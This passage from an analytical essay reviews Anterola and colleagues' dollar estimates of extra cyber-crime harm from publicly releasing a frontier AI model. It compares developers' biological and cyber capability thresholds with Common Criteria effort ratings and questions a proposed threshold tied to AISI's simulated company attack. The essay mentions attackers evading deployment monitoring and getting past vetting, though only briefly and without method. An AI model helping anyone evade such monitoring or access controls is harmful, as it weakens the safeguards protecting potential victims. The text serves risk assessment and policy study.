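| The AI model adds no successful AT3 attacks | $49.9 billion |
| Extra AT3 attempts succeed 8.4% of the time instead of 60% | $52.4 billion |
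| Extra AT1 to AT3 attempts succeed only as often as existing ones | $55.5 billion |
| Existing AT1 to AT3 attackers also get the higher success rates | $164.4 billion |

The two success rates for AT3 are meant to estimate the same quantity. The 60% comes from Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 runs of AISI's simulated company attack, and the 8.4% comes from multiplying the success rates of the ransomware steps. Anterola and colleagues leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. The gap matters less than one would expect, because even a model that added no AT3 successes would still account for $49.9 billion.

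A larger omission is that the headline figure counts only harm from additional attempts, although people who already commit these crimes could use the same AI model. If they also succeeded more often, the estimate would more than double, as the last row shows.

Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative and defend only a weaker claim, that public access would cause more than $1 billion of extra harm a year. This claim holds under every change in the table. The number of extra attempts would have to be about 68 times smaller to bring the central estimate below $1 billion. Phishing for passwords, for example, would have to rise by 0.3% instead of 20%. Such a small rise would hardly show in crime statistics, so the flat phishing figures of 2023 can't settle whether the extra harm would exceed $1 billion.

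The $1 billion figure comes from a California law, SB-53, that concerns damage from a single incident. But the estimate adds up damage from many small frauds over a year, so exceeding $1 billion doesn't mean that a catastrophe is likely.

Unlike a five-factor score, the method can compare ways of releasing the same AI model. Under the central assumptions, filters on a public service reduce the extra harm to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted users reduces it to $0.32 billion. These reductions are the weakest inputs. Anterola and colleagues give no source for them and say auditors would have to measure how often attackers pass the vetting or evade the monitoring.

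### Thresholds that name an actor

Developers' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons usually describe who would get help. The wording below comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and system card of April 2026 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, as Anterola and colleagues quoted it in July 2026. The comparison with Common Criteria levels is approximate and new.

| Threshold | Actor | Closest expertise level |
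|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors | Layman |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People or groups "with basic technical backgrounds" | Between layman and proficient |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | For example, moderately resourced teams backed by experts | Expert or multiple experts |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or an AI model working without human intervention | Expert, or layman if the model does everything |

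The match is loose because the levels measure different things. A science degree counts as a basic technical background, but Common Criteria calls people proficient only if they are familiar with the security of the type of product under attack. "Moderately resourced" also covers money and equipment, which Common Criteria rates separately from skill. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and doesn't mention skill.

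A rating could still make such a threshold more precise. For OpenAI's High threshold, an analyst could ask whether the task needs at least a proficient person without the AI model but only a layman with it. The threshold's baseline is fixed at the tools available in 2021, so a new model increasingly gets credit for help that older models already provide.

Neither the threshold nor the rating includes how many people the help would reach. Anthropic's policy refers to "significantly" helping an actor, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. Other developers have similar problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores all twelve developers below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

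The cyber thresholds are less uniform. OpenAI's High level doesn't specify an actor. It applies when a model removes bottlenecks to "scaling cyber operations", which is closer to the number of attempts than to any of the five factors. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold when Anterola and colleagues compared the documents, but Anthropic still restricted access to Mythos Preview.

Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, that developers strengthen safeguards once a model can complete AISI's simulated company attack. To guard against a lucky run, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success puts the lower end above zero, so the result depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a 5% success rate would fall short of the threshold in about 60% of ten-run tests but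 in fewer than 1% of hundred-run tests.

### Why a simpler score may still be better

One argument for effort ratings is that they involve fewer claims about intent than risk estimates do. Evaluators can test a rating by trying the attack and then correct it, but nobody can similarly test how many people want to cause a blackout or how many months they would spend on it. The 1999 Common Criteria methodology left motivation out of its table for a similar reason.

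Each uncertain quantity in an estimate also adds error. If analysts typically misjudge each of the four quantities in the cyber models by a factor of three, and their errors are independent, their estimate of the harm will typically be wrong by a factor of nine (3^√4). A precise-looking dollar figure can hide this error. An analyst who says only that the attack now needs a proficient person instead of an expert doesn't have to estimate the number of attackers.

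This defence is strongest for rare and severe attacks. Anterola and colleagues could not produce a figure for biological weapons, because there are almost no past cases for estimating a baseline and no accepted test covers the whole task. For phishing, records of past attacks at least provide a starting point, and a rating adds little because the attack is already easy.

The defence also depends on what the rating is used to decide. A laboratory that certifies a smartcard can't influence how many criminals want to attack it, so it loses little by leaving that number out. An AI developer partly controls how many people can use its model, and has to choose whether to release it to everyone, to vetted customers or to nobody. An effort rating for someone who already has the model is the same for a public release as for a release to vetted customers, even if the public release gives a thousand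 times as many people access.
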